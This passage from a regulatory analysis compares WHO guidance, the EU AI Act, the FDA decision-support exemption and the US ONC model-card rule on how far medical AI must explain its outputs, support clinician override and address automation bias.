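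| Text | Explain one output | Describe the model and its testing | Enable override |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization guidance (not binding) | As far as possible | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Only "where applicable" | Yes | Instructions must describe the oversight measures |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Overseers must understand its limits | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for certain uses | No | No |
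| US test for decision-support software | Basis of the advice, as a condition of exemption | Recommended by the FDA | Assumed |
| US health-IT rule (until 28 December 2026) | No | Yes | No |

### The World Health Organization's position

In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments and developers that AI should be explainable "to the extent possible", in a form suited to the person who receives the explanation. It also recommends rigorous testing in the settings where hospitals will use the system, and says people should stay in control of medical decisions.

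The WHO guidance asks for explainability only "to the extent possible", so a hospital could follow it while using a deep neural network that no current method explains faithfully, provided the hospital had tested the network well. The WHO also recognises that explainability and accuracy can conflict.

The advice to test on site is well supported. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. The evidence for explanations is weaker, and tailoring them to the reader may make them more plausible without making them more faithful to the model. In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the WHO warned that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught.

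### What the AI Act asks of manufacturers and hospitals

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as it must for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Most of the information it requires in the instructions for use describes the model rather than explaining individual outputs. This includes the model's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that can make it unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Information about features that help explain an output is required only "where applicable".

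A hospital could arguably interpret a score of "85%" if the instructions showed that about 85 of every 100 patients with that score had pneumonia. The manufacturer could then comply with a table of test results and no heat map. A stricter regulator might want more, and the wording leaves unclear whether the table would be enough. The experiments give more support to the lenient reading. Ventura and colleagues found that a warning about a model's specific weakness helped people judge when to trust it, while heat maps did not significantly help clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

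Article 14, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since planted errors misled even physicians with AI training. Being able to override the AI doesn't guarantee that clinicians will do so when it is wrong. Participants in the experiments on wrong advice could reject it but often followed it anyway. Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice, so a manufacturer could provide a warning and an override button without showing that either works.

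### Later dates for high-risk systems

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to two dates, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives as follows:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
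- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices

The Omnibus did not remove medical devices from the high-risk category or amend the Medical Device Regulation. Its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), names only the AI Act and the EU's regulations on civil aviation and machinery.

In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. If the EU adopts this proposal, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply to these devices directly. Until those articles take effect or the law changes, manufacturers have to follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evaluation and instructions for use but does not require software to explain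 its individual outputs.

### Can a patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act most resembles a right to explanation. It lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies when a deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

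The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is therefore not covered. A woman whose doctor used AI to diagnose heart failure, for example, would normally have no claim under this article. But Annex III includes some healthcare uses, such as emergency triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for care.

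Suppose triage software gives a woman with chest pain a low priority, a nurse follows it, and she waits four hours while having a heart attack. She could ask the hospital what part the software played. The hospital might answer that the software suggested a low priority based on her age, pulse and description of the pain, and that the nurse agreed. That answer would be useful, but the article does not clearly entitle her to an account of how the software weighed each input.

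Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides such a right. AlgoSoc points to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to information about the logic of certain decisions based solely on automated processing. That right would usually not apply when a doctor is involved in the decision.

Two judgments about credit scoring complicate this. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025, it held that the person affected can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

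It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to medicine. If courts applied it there, a patient whose doctor nearly always followed the software would have a stronger claim to an explanation. The explanation might still do little to help her contest the diagnosis, as Ploug and Holm argued.

### The American exemption for software that shows its basis

The United States uses explanations in a different way. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device at all, and its makers need no clearance from the FDA. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the four criteria. The software must:

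1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional
4. be intended to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it

Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so an AI that reads chest X-rays is a device however well it explains its results. It needs the FDA's permission, but no general rule makes that permission depend on an explanation, and many of the devices on the market are black boxes.

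For other software, a company can avoid device regulation by showing clinicians the basis of the advice and meeting the other criteria. If it keeps the basis hidden, it has to go through the FDA. Explanation therefore partly substitutes for the regulator's review, although critics such as Ghassemi and colleagues want rigorous validation because they don't think explanations can protect patients.

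The FDA interprets "basis" broadly. According to CITI Program's summary of the guidance, the agency recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the inputs, how the algorithm was developed and validated, and its known limitations. It also recommends that the output mention missing or unusual inputs and the patient-specific factors behind the result. Of all these items, only the patient-specific factors explain an individual result.

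### How the FDA treats automation bias

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA defined automation bias as over-reliance on a suggestion from an automated system, and mentioned errors of commission and omission. The agency thought the bias was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options, and when clinicians had to act quickly. Software therefore failed the third criterion and remained a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or a risk score for a disease, or if it was meant for time-critical decisions.

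The FDA relaxed this on 6 January 2026, then replaced the new version with another on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples show how small changes can alter the result:

| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
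| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same recommendation, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulates it as a device |

In its revised guidance, the FDA moved its concern about urgency to the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged, and that it is still unclear which decisions count as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will now also consider the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

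Concern about automation bias makes more sense when time is short, because a doctor with two minutes to act may not read the basis for a recommendation even if it is on the screen. However, the evidence on time pressure is limited. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made pathologists rely on the AI slightly more, but they did not switch to wrong answers more often.

The FDA's 2022 view that a list is safer than a single answer has less support. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it headed a list of five as when it appeared alone. One small experiment does not prove that lists are worse, but it suggests that patients lost little protection when the FDA dropped its preference for them. The larger risk is that more software can now reach patients without the agency's review.

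### Will a doctor review the basis if she can see it?

The exemption protects patients only if doctors review the basis and the review exposes mistakes. Roughly,

errors caught by review = wrong recommendations × share reviewed × share of reviews that expose the error

Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice for 50 of 1,000 patients, and reviewing the basis for its advice exposes half of the errors. Doctors would catch 25 errors if they reviewed the basis every time, but only 5 if they reviewed it one time in five.

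Doctors often seem to skip the review. Clinicians admitted this to Naiseh's team, and the physicians in the eye-tracking study did not look noticeably more at the explanations when doses were unsafe.

Requiring physicians to look at the cited passages may not be enough either. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had to rate every passage that CORA cited, yet they still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted, mostly when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer.

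The assumption is more reasonable for simpler software. If a program recommends an antibiotic because the record shows no recent use, a doctor who knows that the patient finished a course last week can see the mistake at once. The basis for a language model's answer is harder to identify, because its written reasons may omit what determined the answer. Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for its silence on AI.

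The fourth criterion also depends on what the software is intended to do. A company could meet it with a display that nobody reads, because the criterion does not require the company to measure how often doctors review the basis for a recommendation, or how often they reject wrong recommendations after doing so.

### The end of the federal model card

In another US rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), made transparency part of its certification of health-record software in 2023 by requiring developers to describe their models. HHS wanted to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information about algorithms. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to HHS (2023).

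From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its validation and performance, its known risks and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes became known collectively as a model card, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. The card did not explain why a particular patient had triggered an alert.

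ONC proposed abolishing these requirements in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

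ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The rule drops many of ONC's other proposals but still removes the source-attribute and risk-management requirements, among others (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). Hospitals and clinicians had objected that removing these requirements would leave them to vet the AI themselves (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

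ONC has a point if model cards were meant to help doctors judge alerts at the bedside. None of the clinical experiments described here tested whether reading a model card helps doctors reject wrong advice, and a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a list of 31 items.

But the people who choose and monitor software have more time and could use the same list. A hospital committee considering the first Epic Sepsis Model would have wanted to know that it used antibiotic orders as an input, and whether anyone had validated it elsewhere. A model card can show a buyer that the developer has not done such a validation, though it cannot make the developer do one. The fact that clinicians rarely use this information at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that it has no value to hospitals.

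Some of this information will remain available, because hospitals can demand it in contracts and the FDA recommends that developers seeking exemption from device regulation provide similar information. But the FDA's guidance is not binding, so a predictive tool that falls outside device regulation may have neither FDA clearance nor a federally required model card. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it has not committed to new transparency requirements.
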